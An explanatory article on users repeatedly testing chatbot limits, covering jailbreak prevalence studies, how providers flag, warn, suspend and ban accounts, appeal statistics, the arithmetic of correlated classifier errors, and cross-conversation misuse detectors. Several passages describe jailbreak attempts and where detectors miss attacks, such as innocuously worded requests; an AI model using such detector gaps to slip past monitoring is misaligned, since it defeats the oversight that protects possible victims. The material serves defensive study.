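# Treating users' repeated boundary-testing as a signal for intervention or help

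## What repeated boundary-testing is and what a provider can do about it

Boundary-testing means repeatedly asking an AI model for something it refuses to provide, or trying to get around its limits, whatever the motive. It happens mostly in conversations with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The companies that run these chatbots, called providers, train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for self-harm instructions, help with violence, or child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which includes AI-generated material).

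Providers also run classifiers, automated systems that score a message, an image or a whole conversation for a type of content or risk. A flag records that a classifier or a person has marked a message, conversation or account as a possible concern. A jailbreak attempt is a prompt written to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Someone who asks the same refused question five times is testing a boundary but has not attempted a jailbreak.

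A user who keeps testing a model's limits poses a technical problem because the model may eventually comply. The persistence also provides some information about the user, though its value is uncertain. A provider may take it as a sign of bad intent and close the account, or as a sign that the user is in trouble and offer help, but either interpretation may be wrong.

### Patterns of persistence

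Three patterns of repeated boundary-testing look quite different in a provider's records. The simplest is rewording a refused request within a single conversation, often within minutes. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this in logs from 2023 to 2025 that users of two public research platforms had agreed to release. He used an AI judge to classify the next message from users who continued after a refusal. Excluding empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% escalated with jailbreak tactics, manipulation or threats. Such tactics appeared in 6.5% of messages that followed an answered request.

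Most people stopped after the refusal. In Kireyev's data, 3,046 of roughly 22,200 conversations that began with a refusal continued, or about one in seven. The real share of persistent users must be somewhat higher, because anyone who abandoned the conversation and started a new one was counted as having stopped. The two platforms also attract enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not apply to consumer products.

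In another pattern, a user returns to one theme over weeks in separate conversations, and each message may look unremarkable on its own. A provider can see this pattern only by linking conversations to an account and keeping some record of what they were about. Someone writing a long novel with violence in it would produce this pattern, and so would someone preoccupied with suicide.

Finally, some people try one kind of jailbreak after another and care little about the subject. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 accounts had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of those accounts, 632 (79%) posted a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The count excludes people who copy a jailbreak and use it in private.

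### Why people do it

Users may test boundaries repeatedly because they are curious, playing, doing security research, writing fiction, irritated by a mistaken refusal, seeking prohibited material, in distress, or planning harm. There is much better evidence for the harmless motives than for the others.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who deliberately made chatbots misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Most of the interviewees did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for amusement. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Many also worried about what untested systems might do, and some wanted a job in the field or an audience on social media. Their jobs ranged from research scientist to inventory work at a cannabis farm, and a few belonged to professional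 red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

These interviews cannot show how rare malice is, because Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and an interviewee with criminal plans would have been unlikely to mention them. The interviews do show that the wording of a request can be very misleading about the user's intent. In several of the games people played, the goal was to get a drug recipe or ideas for crimes, and a transcript of such a game would look much like a sincere request.

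*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 834 who answered the question on refusals, 351 had met one, and 231 said they had tried to get the refused output anyway, 117 of them several times. More than a quarter of these regular users, and about two thirds of those who had ever met a refusal, had therefore tested boundaries, at least in the mildest form. Because the behaviour is so common among ordinary users, it is weak evidence about any one of them.

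In the survey, 129 people wanted to explore the system's capabilities and limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted a specific piece of information, with many naming more than one motive. Grosse and Ebert offered only those three options and a space for other reasons. A respondent in distress would probably have ticked "information", and one who was planning harm had good reason to hide it, so the results are not evidence that either group was absent.

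Two respondents used the free space. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other knew the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

Fiction produces so many flags that it deserves more attention than one survey answer suggests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) is a study of WildChat, one of the two collections of logs that Kireyev used. Fiction made up 34% of the English-language conversations but only 7.1% in a sample limited to one conversation per user, so a small number of very prolific writers account for much of it. Automated moderation tools had labelled 35% of the fiction as toxic. A person who spends a month on a violent story can therefore collect flags at a rate that few people with violent intentions would match.

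Irritation as a reason for repeated testing has some experimental support. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 participants rate chatbot replies. Participants liked correct answers best and refusals least, preferring even false answers that they recognised as less accurate. An explanation made occasional refusals more acceptable but did not help when refusals were frequent. The chatbot declined for lack of knowledge, so the result applies to safety refusals only by analogy. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a consistent finding: when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the conversation stalls and the user either escalates or leaves. Some of the persistence a provider observes may therefore result from how its own model refuses.

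The wish for prohibited material is harder to study, because people who have it seldom volunteer for interviews. Requests to Grok are unusually easy to observe, because it answers many of them publicly on the social network X. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had generated an image. They confirmed that 1,526 of these contained a sexualised image of a real person, made without that person's consent. In January, X had announced technical restrictions against such edits.

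The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. About 80% of these users appear only once. The other 170 account for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%. Fontana and colleagues conclude that restrictions on repeat requesters could reduce the problem without ending it. This seems right, because even a perfect ban after the first offence would have left 839 cases. But they counted only successes, so their data omit anyone whose repeated requests Grok always refused. Repetition matters in this setting because each success has a victim, so a provider can justify a restriction without inferring the user's state of mind.

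In other cases a provider does need to infer intent, which researchers have found hard. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied 2.2 million conversations but didn't measure intent because they considered it too difficult to do reliably. Instead, they counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's side scored above a toxicity threshold, and about 5% did. This measures tone more than purpose, so it includes insults and sexual stories but misses polite requests for something dangerous. By this measure, jailbreaks were no more complex than ordinary chats, so elaborate wording would be a poor way to identify the users who deserve attention.

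### How many users are in distress

None of these studies counted people who push against a chatbot's limits because they are suicidal. The nearest figures describe a wider group. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". A further estimate put the share of weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these shares to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

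OpenAI described the numbers as initial estimates that might change materially, because what it was trying to measure is rare. The base rate, which is the share of all users who pose or face a risk, whether or not they are flagged, is about one in 670 here. A false positive is a flag on someone who does not pose or face that risk, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. When the base rate is very low, precision suffers even if the classifier seldom errs, because a small error rate across a very large number of other users produces many false positives relative to the few real cases. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Further flags on the same account help only if they don't repeat the same mistake.

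The estimates also don't measure how many of these 1.2 million people test boundaries. Some do, as in the case of Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The studies above include no figure for people who are planning to hurt others.

### What a provider can do

The table lists the main responses, roughly from least to most intrusive. A provider can combine them, and it can always do nothing beyond refusing.

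| Response | What happens | Whom it is chiefly meant to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The model declines, and the conversation can go on | Possible victims; the user, if the request concerns self-harm |
| Offer help | The model suggests a professional, a friend or a crisis line, which is a telephone, text or chat service with staff trained to help callers in distress | The user |
| Warn | The model or the provider tells the user that a request breaks a rule or a law, and what may follow | Possible victims; the user, who gets a chance to stop |
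| End the chat | The conversation closes but the account stays open | Possible victims, since safeguards can weaken in a long exchange |
| Suspend | The user loses access to the account for a time | Possible victims and the provider |
| Ban | The provider closes the account permanently | Possible victims and the provider |
| Alert a relative | The provider contacts a parent or another person close to the user | The user |
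| Refer to the police | The provider makes a referral, a report about the user to the police or another authority on its own initiative | Possible victims; sometimes the user |

The order is debatable in places. An adult who loses years of saved work to a ban may suffer more than if the provider had messaged their sister, and for some teenagers a message to a parent would be the worst outcome. The last two rows are a larger step because information about the user leaves the company, and the provider loses control over what other people do with it.

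Even gentle responses involve a choice about persistence, since the chatbot can keep insisting after the user declines. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 17 chatbots and 2,550 conversations about suicidal thoughts in which the user kept turning down outside help. Eight of the chatbots stopped recommending it after the first "no" in at least half of their conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at once, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through nearly ten refusals on average. In one exchange, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers, and the user said they would rather keep talking to it. From then on, it asked about the user's safety but didn't mention outside help again. Suggesting a crisis line ten times may annoy a user as much as refusing a request ten times, but a chatbot that drops the subject may end up as the user's only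 company. Counting recommendations doesn't show which is better for the user.

Before a provider responds severely, it has to decide who is in danger. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that when users seemed to be planning to harm others, a small team of human reviewers read the conversation. The reviewers could ban the account, and the case might go to the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Users at risk of harming themselves got supportive language and a crisis line number. OpenAI was not then reporting them to the police, out of respect for their privacy, and was still considering whether to let users name a contact for it to reach in severe cases. By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), parents who had linked their account to a teenager's could receive a notice if the system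 and trained reviewers detected possible signs of serious self-harm. The company also reported any attempt to upload child sexual abuse material.

In these descriptions, the response depends on who is in danger and how soon. The number of times a user has tried is not a criterion, although it is one of the few things a provider can count exactly. The same count can come from a novelist, a bored student, a suicidal teenager or a man with a plan and a target, and a response that suits one of them may be useless or harmful to another. For example, a ban does little for the teenager, and a crisis line number does not protect the man's target. A provider therefore has to decide case by case whether persistence is enough evidence about a person to justify acting on it and, if so, which action fits.

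## How AI companies count violations and suspend accounts

OpenAI gives little weight to the number of attempts in describing how it handles emergencies, but that number matters in ordinary account enforcement. The large providers review an account's past violations, warn the user, and may close the account if the violations continue. They publish the order of these steps but omit most of the details outsiders would need to judge them, such as how many violations lead to a ban and how many flags are wrong.

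### From a flag to a ban at OpenAI

A message to ChatGPT first goes through automated checks. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds to a flag by warning the user or blocking the reply, and it bans people for "egregious behavior" only in "a very limited set of circumstances".

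A trained reviewer may then look at the case. Because automated systems can miss intent and nuance, reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, confirm a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation, which sometimes ends with a referral to the police. In April 2026 OpenAI described this review as applying to every flagged account or conversation. Within a week, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* said only that the company's team "may review" flagged content, which is more plausible for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

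OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, has the clearest description of how violations are counted. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, required the company to publish it. An automated system tracked each account's history of violations and warned users that they might lose their accounts. If the misuse continued, OpenAI could cut off one service or close the whole account. Human agents had typically reviewed the individual violations that led to a closure.

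Repetition could also make a violation more serious. OpenAI gave uploading CSAM and "repeatedly uploading other violative content" as examples of "egregious" violations that justified closing an account. The company's rules of May 2026 still list severity and past or repeat violations among the factors it considers. OpenAI does not publish how many violations lead to a ban, so a user with two warnings cannot tell how close they are to one.

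Trying to get around a safeguard is itself a violation. OpenAI's current help page on warnings and closures lists attempts to bypass safety filters or content restrictions among the reasons for a warning, along with harmful content and spam. Someone who tries jailbreaks out of curiosity can therefore build up a record without obtaining or wanting anything dangerous. OpenAI adds that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself mean an account will be permanently closed.

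The most common kind of boundary-testing, rewording a refused request, falls between these two rules, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether it counts as a bypass attempt. A strict reading would cover many customers, since Grosse and Ebert found rewording common among ordinary users.

OpenAI has separate guidance for suspensions over violence and over CSAM. It can extend a ban to the same person's other accounts, and it tries to stop that person from opening new ones. Users can appeal a warning, suspension or closure through a link in the email that announces it. In 2024, human agents read the appeals against closures.

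### Frequency, severity and intent at other companies

Google also treats attempts to circumvent safety protections as misuse of its AI products. It notifies users of confirmed violations and, if they repeat them, may restrict their use of those products, their Google account, or both. Many people keep their email and photographs in the same account, so an account restriction can affect much more than access to a chatbot. The restriction notice includes an appeal link. Google's enforcement page has no scale of severity.

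Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, which its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes as versions of its Claude model, each prompted or trained to detect a specific type of violation. Anthropic's help pages list three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and opening an account from a country it doesn't serve. Developers can also connect their own software to Claude through an API. Anthropic warns these customers when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds, which it doesn't publish.

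Anthropic still lets users it has banned for violating its usage policy log in to export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. This reduces the harm of a mistaken ban, since the person may be able to keep their saved work.

Microsoft is the most explicit about how it weighs repetition. Its Azure OpenAI Service sells other businesses access to OpenAI's models, and an abuse-monitoring system scores each customer's pattern of use. Microsoft says the score depends on the frequency and severity of harmful content and on the "intentionality" of the behaviour, giving "recurring jailbreak attempts" as an example. By default, an AI model may review a sample of the flagged material, and authorised employees review it if the automated result is too uncertain. The customer then gets an email and usually a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in cases of severe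 or recurring abuse.

Repeated attempts are reasonable but limited evidence of intent. A person who tries ten jailbreaks in a row surely means to get past the filter, but may not mean to hurt anyone. Most of the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed did not mean to cause harm. Intent is even harder to infer on Azure, where the customer is typically a company and ten attempts on one account may have come from ten different people.

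### Tracing misuse to one end user

If a tutoring company builds its product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI sees a single customer account, which thousands of pupils may be using. To help OpenAI tell them apart, the developer can attach a safety identifier to each request, a string of characters that stays the same for each person. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises developers to hash the username or email address, which turns it into a code that is the same every time but doesn't show the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a code for the session instead.

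The identifier makes it possible to trace misuse to one person. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* says it also reduces the chance that this person's behaviour will disrupt access for everyone else in the organisation. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. Anthropic and Meta accept them too, according to *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, documentation from Vercel, which routes requests to several providers.

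According to its developer guide, OpenAI uses a classifier to detect dangerous requests, currently mainly in biology and chemistry. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. If the developer has supplied identifiers for its end users, OpenAI can act against a single user. It may hold back that person's replies while it runs extra checks, and it blocks the identifier if it is highly confident of a violation.

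OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an identifier. A ChatGPT subscriber can appeal a ban, but a pupil misjudged by the classifier in a tutoring app depends on the developer to regain access. The developer could presumably issue a new identifier, but OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

Microsoft leaves more of the decision to the developer. An Azure dashboard shows each end user's abuse score between 0 and 1, how the score has changed, and what share of the user's requests were abusive. Microsoft advises developers to check the score against other signals before they slow down or suspend anyone.

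The advice is sensible given how the score works. When the feature launched, *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) described the score as a weighted combination of results from several models. The system then listed either all users above a threshold or a fixed number of users with the highest scores. The second method lists users as "abusive" even when nobody has done anything wrong.

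### What a second flag adds

Companies count violations because two flags seem to be stronger evidence than one. How much stronger depends on whether the classifier's errors are independent, meaning that one wrong flag on a person doesn't make another wrong flag on them more likely.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 90% of dangerous users and 1% of all others. Out of a million users, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are not. The table shows how many users in each group receive a first and a second flag.

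| Situation | Dangerous users with these flags | Harmless users with these flags | Chance that such a user is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 90% of 100 = 90 | 1% of 999,900 = 9,999 | 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = about 0.9% |
| Two flags, independent errors | 90% of 90 = 81 | 1% of 9,999 = about 100 | 81 ÷ (81 + 100) = about 45% |
| Two flags, half of the errors repeated | 90% of 90 = 81 | 50% of 9,999 = about 5,000 | 81 ÷ (81 + 5,000) = about 1.6% |

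More than 99 out of 100 users flagged once are harmless, because dangerous users are so rare. On a service with 800 million users, the classifier would wrongly flag about eight million. If the errors are independent, only 1% of these people get a second flag, and the chance that a user flagged twice is dangerous rises to nearly one half. In the last row, half of the wrongly flagged users get a second flag because they keep doing the same harmless thing, so a second flag raises the chance only from 0.9% to 1.6%.

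The difference comes from how much more often dangerous users are flagged than harmless ones. A first flag is 90 times as likely for a dangerous user as for a harmless one (90% against 1%). When half of the errors repeat, a second flag is only 1.8 times as likely (90% against 50%). Even if only one wrongly flagged user in ten were flagged again, the chance that a user flagged twice is dangerous would be about 7.5%, compared with 45% if the errors were independent. If the 5,000 harmless users in the last row kept doing something that the classifier always flags, a third flag would slightly lower the chance, to about 1.4%, because the classifier misses some dangerous users each time.

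Classifiers make this kind of correlated error with novelists and security researchers, whose work keeps producing messages that are wrongly flagged. A crime writer describes a murder in one chapter and an autopsy in the next, and a classifier that reacts to the vocabulary of the first will react to the second. A researcher who tests companies' defences asks about malicious software every working day. Missed cases can be correlated too. If a classifier overlooks a dangerous user who writes politely, it will probably overlook the same person again.

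Real logs contain a lot of this repetition. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) covers 1.5 million user messages, and 37.4% of the flagged ones exactly duplicated an earlier flagged message. Jailbreak texts repeated most, with 6,403 flags coming from 2,199 different texts, including 191 from a single template. Many of the copies may have come from different people, so these figures don't measure how often the same user gets the same wrong flag. But a second flag on an identical text provides no new information about that text.

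Using a different detector for the second check would make the errors more independent, but the result can be hard to interpret. The study compared a word list with an automated moderation tool's harassment signals. Both flagged only about 7% of the messages that at least one of them flagged, partly because they targeted different things. The word list caught demands and jailbreak texts that contained nothing toxic. Only 1.3% of the flags the researchers checked from its hate speech category were correct.

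A provider can therefore get closer to the 45% figure only if the second check uses information that the first did not. Human review is valuable when the reviewer can open the conversation and see, for example, that the flagged sentence comes from chapter twelve of a novel. A reviewer shown only that sentence is likely to repeat the classifier's mistake.

### Detecting misuse across messages and conversations

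Researchers have looked for better ways to use a person's history than counting flags. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists a user's past interactions as a possible input to misuse detection, along with the current prompt, the model's draft reply and background information about the user. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence has to track each user's queries across conversations under a stable identifier, because requests that look harmless individually can be harmful together. *TwinGate* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which checking each message separately missed misuse spread across messages and also flagged too much complex, legitimate work.

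The simplest extension is to score a whole conversation. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) designed a formula for firewalls that sit between an application and a model and have to decide without consulting another model. The formula starts with the highest message score and adds as much as 0.45, depending on what share of the messages match a suspicious pattern. It adds more if the user escalates or tries several kinds of attack, and the firewall blocks the conversation at 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 on the same pattern reach 0.95. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because the average would stay at 0.5 however many of these messages the user sent.

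The formula counts persistence itself as a sign of danger. It adds 0.7 for several near-identical messages in a row, which is enough on its own to block a conversation. Users in Kireyev's logs often repeated themselves this way after a refusal, so a firewall with this rule could block some people who were merely stubborn.

Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. It caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations, mostly role-play, discussions of AI and creative writing. About one test conversation in 18 was an attack, and 81.5% of the flagged conversations were attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would mean that only about 0.75% of flagged conversations were attacks.

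The test was also easier than real use would be. Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from a collection of known jailbreak sentences. The formula caught none of the attacks in two other datasets, where the wording was innocuous. The harmless conversations came almost entirely from WildChat, and Corll kept only those in which every message was labeled non-toxic, which must have removed much of the violent fiction.

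*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a system that tracks a user ID across separate conversations. Experts list the components of known types of attack in advance, and the system reads the model's replies to record which of these components the user has obtained. It flags the user once they have obtained a large enough part of a list. Asking for the same component again doesn't add to the total, so repetition alone can't lead to a flag, as it can in Corll's system.

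One test compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The first judged each conversation separately and found only 44.6% of the attacks, with a precision of 96.2%. Magnet found 75.0%, with a precision of about 95%. The third simply gave a model the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history, and found 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across conversations, and only a little from Magnet's particular method. The percentages for the first detector and Magnet fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 other cases, in which the first detector caught 75 attacks with three false positives and Magnet caught 126 with six.

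Six false positives out of 168 is a rate of about 3.6%. At that rate, if one user in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 0.2% of the users Magnet flagged would be dangerous. The test covered only two kinds of attack, and Isak and Dressman assumed the attacker would stay on one account. They suggest a similar system could detect a user's crisis deepening over weeks, but they haven't tested this.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several detectors that add up risk over a conversation, each set to catch 90% of the attacks in the paper's own benchmark. On about 1,000 ordinary chats, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the detector and the version of the benchmark. A threshold taken from a different dataset flagged all 120 ordinary chats in an earlier sample. *Beyond AUROC* (2026)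 recommends first setting a strict limit on false positives, then measuring how much of each type of attack a detector still catches, and checking the limit against realistic traffic.

Detectors that judge content as it arrives are more accurate in published tests. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector that researchers retrained every week caught more than 99% of jailbreak prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The detector caught 93.1% of the harmful segments of AI agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a model that read only the text. The researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration sample.

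That limit may be acceptable if a flag only pauses one task, but it is far too high for a permanent record. At a rate of 5%, a programmer who ran 100 harmless sessions would collect about five flags, and one who ran 1,000 would collect about 50. A raw count penalizes heavy users even if their work is no riskier than anyone else's. Dividing flags by usage corrects for this, as Microsoft's dashboard does when it shows the share of abusive requests. It doesn't help the novelist, because most of the novelist's messages may contain violence.

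### Mistaken suspensions and appeals

Nobody outside the companies knows how often their deployed systems are wrong. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) noted that there were no public evaluations of the main AI companies' in-house monitoring. Appeals are the closest substitute for such evaluations.

Anthropic has published half-yearly totals, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), with further editions in January and July 2026. The table's appeal figures for the second half of 2025 are Anthropic's, as quoted by No AI Lockout, a users' campaign against unexplained account closures.

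| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Faster automated enforcement could explain both changes if it made more mistakes, but more generous reviewers or a different mix of cases could also have raised the success rate. Anthropic gives no explanation alongside the figures. Its totals also include bans for breaching its terms and for use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how many people lost an account for testing boundaries.

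The share of successful appeals isn't an error rate either. Only about 3.5% of the users banned in early 2026 appealed, and people who believe they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal. Anthropic would have made 42,000 mistakes in those six months if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and about 1.2 million if the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the others. The true number could be even higher, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself and may reject valid ones.

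OpenAI's figures are harder to use. The main figures on its *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests for data and child-safety reports, with no totals for bans or appeals. The company publishes its European moderation data in separate files, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these count warnings as suspensions. The number of suspensions therefore overstates how many people lost access.

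Under the Digital Services Act, social media users can take some disputes to an independent body. The *Transparency Report* (2025) of one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers more than 1,500 decisions made between November 2024 and August 2025. More than three quarters went against the platform. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reported that some of these were default decisions, made because the platform had not supplied the content. The disputes were also a small, self-selected group, and none concerned a chatbot. Even so, the share decided against platforms is so far above Anthropic's reversal rate of 3% to 11% that a company's own reversal rate seems a doubtful measure of its accuracy.

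Unverified complaints from users suggest what a mistake might look like. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer alleges that the company issued a cyber-abuse warning after ordinary work on a tool for exporting customer records. The programmer says OpenAI rejected the appeal without identifying the prompt or the rule. A reply on the forum called the request for clearer information useful feedback and promised to pass it on, but gave no date. If the allegation is true, the programmer is like the harmless users in the last row of the earlier table and may keep getting flagged for continuing the same work.

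Another forum user, jungwuk, in *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, reports losing a ChatGPT account and never receiving the earlier warning that the suspension email mentioned. The user first blamed the instructions for a moderation bot, which told it to delete sexual content involving children. In a later post, the user instead blamed a stranger's message on a Minecraft server, which had passed through the account for translation. The user says that OpenAI rejected the appeal and refused to consider another. The account should be treated with caution because the explanation changed, but both versions are technically possible, and in the second, someone other than the account holder wrote the offending words.

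## Chatbots that end the conversation

A provider can close a conversation that has gone wrong without suspending the user's whole account. Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to do this in August 2025, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. OpenAI announced a similar feature for ChatGPT in October 2026 to interrupt people who are dwelling on violence.

### When Claude may end a chat

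Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) introduced the ability to end conversations for two models in the company's consumer chat apps. Claude may end a conversation if the user explicitly asks it to. Otherwise, it may do so only as a last resort, when "multiple attempts at redirection" (steering the user towards something Claude can help with) have failed and no hope of a productive exchange remains.

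Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts must come before Claude ends a conversation, so the decision depends on Claude's judgement in each case. Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, even when they discuss very controversial subjects. In *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger the feature, but the model kept chatting. This result is consistent with a high threshold, but a single attempt is weak evidence.

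Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. A suicidal person who keeps asking for something Claude refuses should therefore be able to continue the conversation. This protection depends on Claude detecting the risk, and someone who has felt hopeless for months and spends an evening insulting the chatbot may not appear to be in imminent danger.

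Once Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it. Their other conversations are unaffected, and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat to continue from there in a new branch, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose long-running conversations.

Branching reduces the harm from a mistaken ending, but it also makes a justified one easy to undo. Someone testing jailbreaks can rewrite their last message and continue with nearly all of the earlier conversation intact, at least until Claude ends that branch too. A company mainly trying to stop misuse would probably have designed the feature differently.

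### The tests behind the feature

Anthropic developed the feature mainly as part of its research on the possible welfare of AI models. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, that is, whether its interests matter for their own sake. It describes letting a model leave a potentially distressing interaction as a precaution with little downside, in case models do have moral status. It also says the feature has some relevance to alignment and safeguards.

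Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic studied the model's self-reported and behavioural preferences. The model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. When researchers let it end conversations with simulated users, it tended to end the harmful ones. The harmful requests included sexual content involving minors and information that could enable large-scale violence or terrorism.

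This behaviour arose mainly when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them. In its welfare research, Anthropic considers such persistence as something that might be bad for the model, whereas in account enforcement it is evidence about the user.

The tests are reasonable evidence of how Claude behaves but much weaker evidence that it feels anything. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse these requests, and a model trained to avoid a task would probably show an aversion to it whether or not it had experiences. The argument for a precaution requires only some chance that the model can be harmed and a small downside for users. That downside depends largely on how often Claude ends chats it should have continued. According to Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, Anthropic hasn't published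 figures even on how often Claude ends chats.

### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The rule took effect on 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company said the rule would apply only in extreme cases where users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose".

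The rule exempts common kinds of frustration and pushback, dark themes in creative work, and the testing and study of models. A programmer can still swear at Claude over broken code, and a novelist can still write a torture scene. Most of the harmless boundary-testing described earlier would be exempt.

Anthropic enforces its rule against sustained, needless abuse of AI models with a feature it already had, Claude's ability to end a conversation. By November 2026, Claude could end extreme conversations on the Claude.ai website and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). A user could also, in principle, lose an account over cruelty to a model without ever having asked for anything dangerous, because cruelty now violates the usage policy and repeated violations are one of Anthropic's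 grounds for closing an account.

The words "no discernible purpose" will be hard to apply to people in distress. Someone who is lonely, drunk or in crisis may abuse a chatbot for a reason they never mention. Crisis lines also set limits on abusive callers, but they have trained staff to make that judgement.

Most public criticism has been about whether there is anyone to protect. Goa complains that Anthropic won't say what the rule protects, and points to two estimates of the chance that Claude is conscious. Kyle Fish, who researches model welfare at Anthropic, put it at 15% in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself 15–20%, according to the technical report Anthropic published with the model. Fish's number is a personal judgement and the model's answer depends heavily on its training, so neither is a measurement.

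Goa also notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. If they are right, the welfare argument for the rule fails, but a provider could still close abusive chats for its users' sake.

### ChatGPT and conversations fixated on violence

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to automatically end a conversation that showed signs of someone fixating on violence or on the idea of seriously harming another person. If this happened in several chats, OpenAI might temporarily suspend the account, which it calls a pause. The company also said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarizes the announcement in detail.

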